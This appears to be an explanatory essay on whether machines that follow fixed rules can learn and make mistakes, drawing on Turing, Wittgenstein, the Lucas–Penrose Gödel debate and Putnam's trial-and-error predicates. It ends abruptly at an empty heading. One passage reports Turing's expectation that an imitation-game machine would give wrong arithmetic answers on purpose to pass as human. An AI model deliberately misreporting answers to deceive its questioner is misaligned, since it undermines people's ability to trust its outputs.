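# Can a machine that follows rules mechanically learn openly and make mistakes?

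## Why would following rules mechanically seem to exclude learning and error?

A digital computer carries out instructions, and at each step its program and the contents of its memory determine what it does next. Programs that learn run in the same way. They get better at recognising faces or translating sentences by working through examples, yet they still get some cases wrong, including cases that nobody foresaw. Philosophers and mathematicians have long disagreed about whether such machines literally learn or make mistakes. Ada Lovelace doubted in 1843 that a calculating engine could originate anything, and the mathematician Alan Turing answered her in 1950 with a defence of learning machines. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing attended, raised the more general question of what it is for a person or a machine to go on correctly from a few examples.

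The apparent conflict consists of three claims, each of which looks true on its own:

- A machine's rules and present state fix its next step.
- A learner acquires ways of going on that nobody laid down beforehand.
- A learner can be wrong.

One difficulty is explaining how a machine that follows fixed rules could change. If the rules determine what it will do with any input, they also determine what it will do after a thousand examples, so it is hard to see what has changed. If the rules themselves have changed, something must have determined how, and that seems to be the real set of rules.

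Following rules mechanically also seems to exclude error. A machine in working order does exactly what its rules require, so its output is never wrong by those rules. A machine that departs from them has broken down, which is not what people mean when they say a child has made a mistake in subtraction.

Following rules mechanically also seems to exclude open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing or learning things that nobody foresaw or listed in advance. The instructions and examples in any lesson are finite, but there is no limit to the new cases a learner may apply them to. It is unclear what makes one response to a new case the right continuation.

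Resolving one of these difficulties does not necessarily help with the others. A turnstile counter changes state over the day, but nobody would say it discovers anything. A pocket calculator with a faulty entry in its multiplication table will give wrong products for years without learning anything. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) showed that a machine with a finite table of instructions can print the digits of π without end. Such a machine will reach digits that no one has seen, although its table never changes. Explaining how a machine can change therefore does not explain what would make its new behaviour a mistake.

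### Mechanical procedures

In logic, "mechanical" is a technical term, and a mechanical procedure does not require a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a procedure: it has a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a person could carry it out with paper and pencil; and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication is a familiar example.

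The condition about insight is vague, and in 1936 Turing replaced it with something exact. He began with the human clerks who did calculations for a living, who were then called "computers". The clerk works on squared paper, which Turing reduced to a single line of squares, a tape. He can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. He can see at most a fixed number of squares at once, and has finitely many "states of mind". In one step he changes at most one symbol, or shifts his attention to squares a limited distance away. The symbols he sees and his state of mind determine what he does and his next state of mind. Turing then showed that a written note could replace the state of mind. The clerk could stop after every step, go away and forget everything, as long as he left a note that let him do one more step and write the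 next note. A machine can do this kind of work, with one internal configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind.

The clerk has "no authority to deviate" from his rules in any detail, as Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), put it. The simplest machine in that paper is a wheel with three positions, which clicks round once a second unless someone holds it with a lever; a lamp lights in one of the positions. A table of six entries gives the next position for every combination of present position and lever setting. The Manchester computer of the day had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, but Turing put it in the same class of machine. (The "present state" in the first of the three claims has to include whatever comes in from outside, such as the setting of the lever.)

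Adding a random element frees a machine from its rules less than one might expect. Turing considers a computer with an instruction to throw a die and store the result. The program still determines what the machine does with each result, even though it doesn't determine how the die falls. An observer could not normally tell such a machine from one that based its choices on the digits of π.

### Training a network

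A neural network, the kind of program behind most current learning systems, is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of them. The program takes numbers that encode a picture or a sentence, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. It repeats these steps layer after layer, then outputs numbers that encode an answer. The weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them automatically.

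A toy program with a single weight, w, illustrates the procedure. Its formula is "next number = present number + w", and w starts at 0.5. The trainer supplies an example in which 12 follows 10. The program computes 10.5, which is 1.5 too low. Training needs a measure of error that grows as the output gets further from the example. A common choice is the square of the difference, here 2.25. Calculus shows that the slope of this error with respect to w is −3, so the error falls as w rises, and the program increases w by a small fraction of the slope's size. If the fraction is one tenth, w becomes 0.8, the next output is 10.8 and the squared difference drops to 1.44. Thirty such steps bring w to within 0.002 of 2.

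The toy now gives very nearly 1002 after 1000, although 1000 was not in its training. A system's generalisation is how it responds to cases it was not trained on. Trainers usually measure it by holding back some examples and testing the system on those.

Turing's clerk could do all of this arithmetic with enough paper and patience, so a network is no exception to the claim that rules and state fix the next step. Yet the toy program's author never wrote an instruction to add 2. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of rule. A machine's rules of operation are the fixed instructions that determine everything it does, including how it changes with experience. In the toy program, they are the formula and the procedure for adjusting w. A learned rule, such as adding 2, is a way of responding that the machine acquires through training and may later lose or revise. Philosophers dispute whether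 adding 2 is then a rule for the machine or only a convenient description for the people watching it.

The toy could generalise in very few ways, because its formula can only add the same amount every time. A network with millions of weights can generalise in far more ways. Many settings of those weights would match every example up to 1000 but give different answers beyond that.

### The pupil and the order to add 2

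Wittgenstein described a human case of this in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher is training a pupil to write series of numbers. The teacher first guides the pupil's hand through the figures 0 to 9, and further progress then depends on whether the pupil continues on his own. Some learners write the figures in random order. Others make a systematic mistake and write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, though Wittgenstein notes that no sharp line divides random mistakes from systematic ones. By section 185, the pupil has mastered the natural numbers, learnt to write other series at orders such as "+2", and done exercises and passed tests on numbers up to 1000.

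The teacher now asks the pupil to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil does not understand. He thought this was what he was meant to do, and he may point to the earlier numbers and insist that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because he got them all right. Wittgenstein suggests that this person may naturally understand the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

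Saying that the teacher meant 1002 does not settle the disagreement. When he gave the order, he is unlikely to have thought about whether 1868 should follow 1866, or 100036 follow 100034. He may answer that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. But he and the pupil disagree about exactly what follows from that sentence.

Ordinary counting has the same structure. In *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the ‘Finitude’ of Language*, Livingston recounts that Wittgenstein asked the audience at one of his 1939 lectures how many numerals they had learnt to write down. Turing answered "aleph-null", the size of the infinite set of counting numbers. Wittgenstein accepted the answer but denied that aleph-null is an enormous number. On Livingston's reading, the answer correctly describes a capacity people have, and the puzzle is how a finite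 stock of signs and lessons can underlie it.

The story of the pupil also requires a distinction between according with a rule and following it. An action accords with a rule if it is what the rule requires, whatever its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. To follow a rule is to act as it requires because of the rule, treating it as a standard. Wittgenstein imagines an untrained pupil who looks at a written word and happens to make roughly the right sound. The sound accords with the rules of spelling, but the teacher says that the pupil is not reading and made the sound by accident. The same answers can also accord with many different rules. Up to 1000, the number-writing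 pupil's answers accord with "add 2", with the rule that changes at 1000, and with any number of rules that change later.

It may be hard to tell which of these rules he was following when he wrote 998 because there isn't enough evidence. This is underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several rules, though one of them may be the right one. A doctor is in this position when test results fit two diseases, even though there is a fact about which one the patient has. Further tests help. If the teacher had set exercises up to 1100, he would have discovered this pupil's peculiarity, though not one that shows up only at a million. Indeterminacy is more drastic, because no test would help if there were no fact that made one of the competing rules the right one, just as there is no fact about the blood group of a character in a novel whose author never mentioned it.

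Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, describes how some readers of Wittgenstein move from the milder doubt to the drastic one. On their reading, the pupil's past behaviour leaves open which rule he has caught on to, but that seems to threaten only our knowledge of other people. The teacher then looks back at his own mind when he gave the order, finds nothing there that specifically settles what comes after 1000, and is no better placed to say which rule he himself meant. Saul Kripke sharpened the point in 1982 with an invented rival to addition, "quus". His sceptic grants a speaker access to every relevant fact about his own mind and behaviour, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the challenge as a doubt about whether there is any fact about which rule the speaker meant, though it notes that Ginsborg dissents. Other readers, including John McDowell, hold that Wittgenstein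 wanted to expose a false picture that makes the problem look real.

### Unreliable and fallible

Irregular behavior alone does not make learners capable of error. If a stone rolling down a hill leaves the path a surveyor predicted, only the surveyor has made an error, because no standard of right and wrong applies to how the stone rolls.

Machines can go off course in the same way. Wittgenstein remarks that people who speak of a machine's movements as if they were already in it forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. An engine with a bent rod is unreliable in the sense that it does not regularly do what its owners want. To be fallible, a system must also be able to give an answer that is wrong by a standard that applies to the system itself. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a related point about language, that using words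 differs from making "mere noise" because words can be used correctly or incorrectly.

A person can be fallible without being unreliable. Wittgenstein's pupil may write 1004 after 1000 every time anyone asks, and by the teacher's standard he is wrong every time. A bookkeeper who has not made a mistake in forty years is very reliable, but she is still fallible because her entries are supposed to match the accounts and could fail to.

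A trained network is harder to place. Suppose it labels a photograph of a wolf "dog". The network need not have malfunctioned, since its formula and weights yield that label. The label is false, and the measure of error used in training would be high. But people chose that measure, just as people decided what they wanted from the engine, and it is debatable whether their choice makes it a standard for the network itself or only one they apply to its output. The toy program's first example raises the same question. Its answer of 10.5 was exactly what its formula required with w at 0.5, but it was 1.5 below the number the trainer wanted.

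## How did Turing fit learning and mistakes into a machine with fixed rules?

Towards the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing asked, "How can the rules of operation of the machine change?" The rules should completely describe how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, so they can never change. Turing accepted this, but answered that learning changes rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which claim only "an ephemeral validity". He suggested that readers might draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

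Turing left his readers to draw the parallel with the United States Constitution. Presumably he was thinking of ordinary laws, which Congress passes and repeals by a procedure set out in the Constitution. American law changed a great deal between 1850 and 1950, while the procedure for making it stayed much the same. A machine's rules of operation would then correspond to the Constitution, and its learned rules to ordinary laws. The parallel is not exact, because Americans can also amend the Constitution, whereas nothing that happens to a learning machine changes its rules of operation.

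### Programs that alter themselves

Turing was already working towards this answer in 1947, when he lectured on his design for a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. People often said that computing machines could only carry out their instructions. Turing agreed in one sense, since a machine that did anything else would have made a mistake. He also agreed that users had so far given machines only jobs that they had thought out in detail. But he asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial "instruction tables", his term for programs, could occasionally modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, but the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps getting the results its users first wanted by a much more efficient method. Nobody would have foreseen this progress, which Turing compared to that of a pupil who owes a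 good deal to his teacher but has gone much further through his own efforts.

A program can modify itself because the machine stores instructions in the same form as the numbers it works on. In the 1950 paper, Turing gives the example of an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The machine might store this instruction as the number 6809430217, in which the final 17 stands for the operation. If the machine adds 100 to that number, as it could to any other, the instruction becomes 6809430317, which uses position 4303 instead of 4302.

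The changing instructions Turing described in 1947 are compatible with the unchanging rules he described in 1950, because the part of the computer he calls the "control" always reads and carries out instructions in the same way, whatever they have become. Let *s* stand for everything in the machine's store and *u* for whatever comes in from outside. A fixed rule F gives the next contents of the store, F(*s*, *u*), and a fixed rule G gives the machine's answer to a question *x*, G(*s*, *x*). The same question can get different answers at different times because *s* changes.

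### One weight and one example

A program with a single weight is enough to show this at work. The toy program described earlier added its weight to the number it received. This one multiplies, so its answer to *x* is *w*·*x*. After each example it adjusts the weight by a fixed update, in which ":=" means "becomes":

*w* := *w* + 0.5(target − *w*·*x*)*x*

The program subtracts its answer from the target, multiplies the difference by *x* and by one half, and adds the result to *w*. Suppose that *w* starts at 0 and the trainer repeatedly presents a single example, in which *x* is 1 and the target is 2.

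| Times presented | *w* | Answer to *x* = 1 | Answer to *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each presentation halves the remaining shortfall, so *w* approaches 2 and the answer to 3 approaches 6. The same update rule applies in every row, but it changes the weight and therefore the program's response to every number except 0, including numbers the trainer never mentioned.

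The trainer never specified the answer for 3. His example fits both "double it", which gives 6, and "add one", which gives 4. The program's answer approaches 6 because its formula multiplies. If the programmer had written *x* + *w* instead, with the update *w* := *w* + 0.5(target − (*x* + *w*)), the same example would have moved the weight through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the answer for 3 through 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875, approaching 4. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner favour one continuation of its examples over others that fit equally well. Here the bias lies entirely in the rules of operation. The comparison with the Constitution somewhat obscures this, because a legislature can pass almost any law, but the multiplying program could never learn to add one, however many examples it was given.

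The distinction between fixed and changing rules explains how a machine can change, but not which changes count as learning. A turnstile counter also has a fixed F and a changing *s*. Turing describes learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". The target is the criterion in the one-weight program, but a turnstile counter has no criterion to satisfy.

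### The child machine

Turing wanted machines to learn partly to save labour. His test for machine intelligence was the imitation game, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well, at least against a blind man. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate might write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learnt, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's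 judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change to fix it.

Some of the teaching would work by reward and punishment, which Turing defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes whatever happened just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. His 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, describes a machine of this sort in more detail. Part of its configuration, which he called its "character", may vary at random. Pleasure tends to fix the character, while pain tends to disrupt it, so that fixed features start to vary again. By 1950 he had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

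Rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well. The machine would sort statements by their status, such as conjectures, proved theorems and statements from an authority. If it had classed "Everything that teacher says is true" as well established, and the teacher then told it to do its homework, it would infer that the order was well established too. The machine would be built so that it then started the homework.

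The orders that interested him most concerned reasoning. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic permit a very large number of steps without determining which to take. Turing imagined maxims for choosing among them, such as not using a slower method when another has proved quicker. Good maxims distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, although both reason soundly. A teacher might supply some maxims, and the machine might arrive at others by induction from its own experience, so its maxims could change while the rules of logic stayed fixed.

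Turing also thought it wise to give the learner a random element. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works. Random picking requires no record of earlier tries, but it may repeat some of them. Searching in order avoids repeats but may have to cross a long stretch with no solutions. The example favours searching in order, because 81 is the only solution and comes up on the thirty-first try. But many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy a teacher, and Turing expected the random method to do better when there are many solutions.

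In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a radio talk from about 1951, Turing considered how a trainer might cheat. Someone who knew how the machine worked could choose its experiences so that they automatically built up a structure he had planned in advance. Turing thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. To prevent this, he proposed that a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the mechanism should do all the teaching. The mechanic who had built the machine could keep it running, and return it to an earlier state if he suspected a fault, but could not take part in the lessons. The precaution makes sense only if learning has to produce something that nobody had already put into the lessons.

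### Lovelace's objection

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might be able to predict some of its behaviour. In an ordinary computation, by contrast, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and manages it only with a struggle. Given the teacher's ignorance, Turing found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

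Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing pointed out that she did not write that it could do "only" this. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, who in 1949 had read her remark as leaving open whether someone might build a machine that learns. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital learning machine, whatever Lovelace and Babbage supposed.

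Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong. He foresaw the retort that such surprises come from a creative act by the person surprised and reflect no credit on the machine. But he thought the objection also rested on the fallacy that whoever knows a fact at once knows all its consequences, a mistake to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone. A person can write every line of a program and still not know what it will print. An outsider may be unable to predict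 its output even after watching it run. In reply to a separate argument, about the informality of human behaviour, Turing mentioned a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

These replies refute the claim that programmers always foresee what their programs will do, but they do less to show that a machine originates anything. A roulette wheel surprises gamblers too, and nobody credits it with originating anything. The 1947 comparison with a pupil is stronger because the learner's own work explains the improvement. In the one-weight program, neither the programmer nor the trainer wrote down "double it", but the programmer's formula could only ever multiply by some number, and Lovelace could fairly have said that he ordered it to do that. Her objection is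 harder to sustain against a learner that could have ended up in very many different ways, but Turing does not say at what point it stops applying.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing's list of things people say machines cannot do includes making mistakes, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought the claim about mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that by definition never break down, and in that sense machines can never make mistakes. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output has a meaning and states something false. A machine in perfect order can make this kind of error. It might type "0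 = 1" repeatedly or, in Turing's more useful example, draw conclusions by scientific induction, a method that is bound to give a false result now and then.

Suppose a machine tests a formula on one number after another and prints a general statement once the first thirty cases agree. Its user has it test whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime. For *n* = 0, 1 and 2 the formula gives 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime. The next twenty-seven values are prime too, so the machine prints that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. This is false, because when *n* is 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Yet the machine has no mechanical fault, and all its calculations were correct. A longer test would have caught this exception, but however many cases the machine checks, some other formula will hold for all of them and fail on a later one.

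A machine can follow its rules exactly and still be wrong, because those rules may require it to print something false. For example, a network that labels a wolf "dog" without malfunctioning makes an error of conclusion.

Turing's definition also covers some outputs that few people would call mistakes. An interrogator could identify a machine in the imitation game by its accuracy at arithmetic, so he expected a machine programmed for the game to give some wrong answers on purpose. In one example from his paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and Turing does not comment on the error. If a machine gave that answer to pass for a person, the false answer was what its task required.

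Later in the paper Turing connected mistakes with learning, in a passage that the journal *Mind* seems to have misprinted. In the printed text, a machine prepared by teaching is likely to have human fallibility "omitted in a rather natural way". The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), presumes that "omitted" is a misprint. The next sentence supports him, because Turing writes there that learned processes do not give "a hundred per cent. certainty of result", and that if they did, they could not be unlearnt.

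The one-weight program shows what Turing may have had in mind. After three presentations its weight is 1.75. If the trainer then presents *x* = 1 with the target 1 twice, the same update rule lowers the weight to 1.375 and then to 1.1875, and the answer to 3 falls from 5.25 to 4.125 and then to 3.5625. The earlier lesson can fade because the program can still change the weight. If training had made the response certain, later examples could not have changed it.

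On this reading, Turing's remark is about whether a machine will keep responding as it does now, not whether its response is right. A program whose weight is exactly 2 doubles every number correctly, yet the trainer could still teach it something else. Engineers often freeze a network's weights when training ends. The frozen network cannot unlearn anything, but it still gets some cases wrong. The remark therefore explains why learned rules can be revised, but not why they can be wrong.

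### Gödel's theorem and the infallible machine

Turing's most important use of fallibility was against an argument from mathematical logic. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, in which exact rules derive theorems from given axioms. The theorem applies to any such system that is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove the formula's denial, and so would be inconsistent. The formula is therefore unprovable in the system, which makes it true. A machine can print the theorems of a system one after another, so a limit on what systems can prove is also a limit on machines. But people who follow Gödel's reasoning seem able to see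 the truth of a formula that the machine will never print.

In 1950 Turing preferred a version that refers to machines directly. Suppose a machine M, which answers questions with "Yes" or "No", is asked whether another machine, D, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Turing says only that M must fail if D bears a certain simple relation to it. In one such relation, D responds to every question by working out how M would reply to the question about D, then giving the opposite answer. If M's reply is "No", D answers "Yes", so M is wrong. If M's reply is "Yes", D only ever answers "No", so M is wrong again. If M never replies, D waits forever and never answers "Yes", so M has failed to give the correct reply, "No".

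An onlooker seems to do better than M because he can tell that "No" is correct. He can tell this only if he knows that M will stay silent. He expects silence because any reply from M would be wrong and M never gives wrong replies. If M might make a mistake, he must wait to see whether it replies.

Turing had seen the importance of this condition by 1947. He described the objection that a machine for sorting provable formulae from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to give an answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, whose designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. He pointed out that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but people tend to overlook those blunders and let them try again. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot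 also be intelligent," he said, and he added that the theorems have no bearing on how much intelligence a machine may show if no one claims it is infallible. In the 1951 talk he went further, saying that the danger of mistakes is an unavoidable consequence of a mathematician's power to find an entirely new method, and that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods.

Turing thought that allowing a machine to make mistakes was not enough. A machine that prints every possible statement sooner or later is easy to build, and it would print every truth. But it would probably print falsehoods just as often, so its verdicts would be worthless. Turing claimed that a learning machine would print a higher proportion of true statements, but he conceded that he could not make this claim exact.

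Copeland suggests that, for Turing, learning ultimately defeats the objection. In the simplest case, a human tutor gives the machine a better method each time it gets a problem wrong. The machine in effect becomes a different Turing machine, which can prove more than the old one. The machine might also search for better methods by itself. In a letter to the mathematician Max Newman, Turing wrote that by choosing suitable machines one could, in a sense, approximate truth by provability as closely as one pleased.

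The machine's fixed rules limit this defence. If a machine improves its methods without outside help, its rules and starting state determine in advance every method it will use, so everything it ever prints comes from a single procedure. If its statements never contradict each other, Gödel's theorem applies to that procedure as to any other. Learning therefore lets the machine escape the theorem only if it receives something new from outside or sometimes asserts things that it later has to withdraw. Turing's defence thus depends more on his plea that machines may make mistakes than on his appeal to learning.

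Newman made a different point in October 1949, at a Manchester seminar whose notes Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that the truths Gödel's method finds outside a system come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. He concluded that logic alone could not settle whether minds are machines.

### Lucas and Penrose

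In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem settles the question. He reasoned that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but a human can see is true, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. Newman's reply does little to weaken this argument. If someone improves the machine by adding the missing formula, the new machine has its own missing formula, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

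Turing had already remarked that a person's "petty triumph" over one machine is not a triumph over all machines at once, and that there might always be a cleverer machine. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Argument* (Buechner, 2020) recounts a more exact objection that the philosopher David Lewis made in 1969. Lewis argued that to be sure of beating every machine, Lucas would have to be able to prove all the theorems of a system that Lewis called Lucas arithmetic. That system has rules of inference that may need infinitely many premises, and Lewis doubted that a finite human could use them. Lucas replied in 1970 that Lewis had missed the dialectical character of his argument, in which he responds to whatever machine his opponent puts forward. Lewis answered in 1979 that even on those terms, Lucas could not be sure of proving the formula for whichever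 machine he faced.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a subtler version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), part of which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. In this version, a mathematician supposes that she is F, a system that contains every method of mathematical proof available to human beings. Because she trusts her own methods, she must trust F, and also F′, the larger system formed by adding this supposition to F. She can then infer that the Gödel formula of F′ is true and that F′ cannot prove it. But she has reached the formula using only her own methods and the supposition, which are exactly what F′ contains. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that she is not F.

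*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports Penrose's general conclusion that mathematicians do not establish truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, that is, never to yield a falsehood. This conclusion allows that they might still use a mechanical procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose thought this implausible, because the procedures available to mathematicians should all be knowable, and mathematicians do not seem to be blindly following an algorithm too complex for anyone to understand.

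Hilary Putnam argued in 1995 that the program describing a human mind, if there is one, might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Nobody could then see that it was consistent, so people would be no better off than the machine, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Buechner thinks it is up to Penrose to rule out this possibility. Turing's account of learning makes it natural to expect, since education might well produce a mind whose workings neither it nor its teachers understand.

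Others have asked what kind of assurance of a system's consistency the argument needs. The logician Georg Kreisel observed in 1972 that Gödel's results rule out a mathematical demonstration of consistency by the system's own finite methods, but not every way of showing it. Weaker evidence, such as statistical or philosophical reasoning, might still support it. Buechner argues that if people rely on such evidence, a machine might too, and the supposed difference between them disappears. Penrose later suggested that mathematicians have to trust the systems they use, and Buechner similarly replies that Penrose would need to show that a machine cannot trust them too. Kreisel thought that confidence in a system comes from reflecting on what its terms are intended to mean. This leaves people one possible advantage, because it is an open question whether any program could reflect in this way.

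Turing's own answer was that people make mistakes. A defender of Lucas might reply that human mistakes are like errors of functioning, so a mathematician who contradicts herself has merely slipped and her underlying method is still consistent. Turing's observation that mistakes come with the search for new methods counts against this reply, because a promising method that turns out to be unsound is more than a slip. Penrose acknowledged a loophole of this kind in a 1999 preface, saying that human mathematical understanding might be only approximately correct. He referred readers to *Shadows of the Mind* for a discussion of it, but Buechner judges that the book does not contain one. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) locates fallibility earlier, in a mathematician's choice of starting assumptions. That choice can go wrong and follows no precise calculus, but Gödel's theorem does not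 prevent a machine from making it.

Copeland adds that the argument, if it worked, would exclude much more than digital computers. It applies equally to Turing's "oracle machines", imaginary devices that can obtain answers no ordinary computer could work out, so it is hard to say what scientific account of the mind would be left. Penrose accepts that the argument applies very widely and has called the mind "something very mysterious". According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, though they disagree about where the fault lies. The exchange still supports the point Turing needed, that the theorems do not stop a machine from learning mathematics as people do, with some false conclusions along the way.

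### Wrong by what standard?

Turing's account of those false conclusions depends on the machine's output having a meaning, but he does not say who or what gives it one. The line "0 = 1" is false if the signs have their usual meanings. If "=" meant "is less than", the machine that types this line repeatedly would be right every time, with no change to its wiring or program.

The one-weight program has the same gap. After three presentations, its answer to 3 is 5.25. That is 0.75 too low if the trainer was teaching it to double and 1.25 too high if he was teaching it to add one. His only example fits both rules, and he has given no target for 3. The formula moves the program towards doubling, but it doesn't determine which rule the trainer wanted. If he wanted it to add one, the program is heading for the wrong answer.

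When Turing mentions a standard, it comes from people. He said in 1947 that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt itself "to their standards", and he recommended chess because the opponent's moves would supply such contact. Wittgenstein commented that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate", and Lupacchini (2026) takes this comment as her starting point in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*. A human clerk is answerable to the rules of arithmetic as well as to his employer, and the two can conflict. Suppose a careless teacher rewards a child machine whenever it answers 54 to 7 × 8. The machine soon gives that answer every time, and by the teacher's standard it has learnt the lesson. By Turing's definition each of those answers is an error of conclusion, but he does not explain why arithmetic, rather than the teacher, should decide what counts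 as a mistake for that machine.

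## Can a fixed procedure correct its errors without ever being certain?

Turing wanted to let machines give an occasional wrong answer, but he could not say exactly how a fallible machine would do better than one that printed true and false statements alike. Hilary Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold each gave an exact account in papers published in the same 1965 issue of The Journal of Symbolic Logic.

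Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, started from the decision procedure, which answers "yes" or "no" to each question of some kind and then stops. He let the machine change its answer any finite number of times, and he did not require a way to tell whether it had finished changing. Its last answer must still be correct. Someone who always believes the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and be right after that, but will never be sure that the mistakes are over.

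Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the machine's answer to question *x* at stage *y*, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The machine computes *f* by fixed rules. It answers *x* correctly in the limit if *f*(*x*, *y*) has the right value from some stage onwards. Putnam called a property a trial-and-error predicate if some machine can test it in this way.

### Will this program ever stop?

No machine can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The argument about the machines M and D, which Turing used in 1950, shows why. Yet a simple procedure answers the question in the limit. It starts with the guess "never halts" and runs the program one step at a time. If the program stops, the procedure switches to "halts" and keeps that answer.

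The procedure changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is right for every program. If a program stops at step 1,000,000, the procedure is wrong until then and right afterwards. If the program never stops, the procedure is right from the start, but no stage of the run confirms this, because the program might still stop at the next step.

*Complexity and intelligence* (Parisi, 2018) describes a program that looks for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds any. Mathematicians have proved the theorem, so we know the program will never stop. A similar program could look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether that one will stop. The trial-and-error procedure gives the same answer for both programs. We are certain about the Fermat program because of the proof, and running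 it for longer would never have made us certain.

D defeats M by doing the opposite of what M predicts, but this no longer works if M can revise its replies. If M replies "No" and D then answers "Yes", M changes its reply to "Yes" and is right, because D cannot take its answer back. To defeat M, D would have to wait for M's final reply, but it cannot tell which reply is final.

Putnam proved that trial and error can settle exactly those questions that a machine could decide if it could look up whether any given program stops. It cannot settle others, such as whether a program stops for every number it is given. He also considered machines with a fixed limit on their changes of mind. A machine needs at most two changes, for instance, to test whether exactly one of two programs stops. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one program stops, and returns to "no" if the other does too.

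### Why a reliable learner has to risk error

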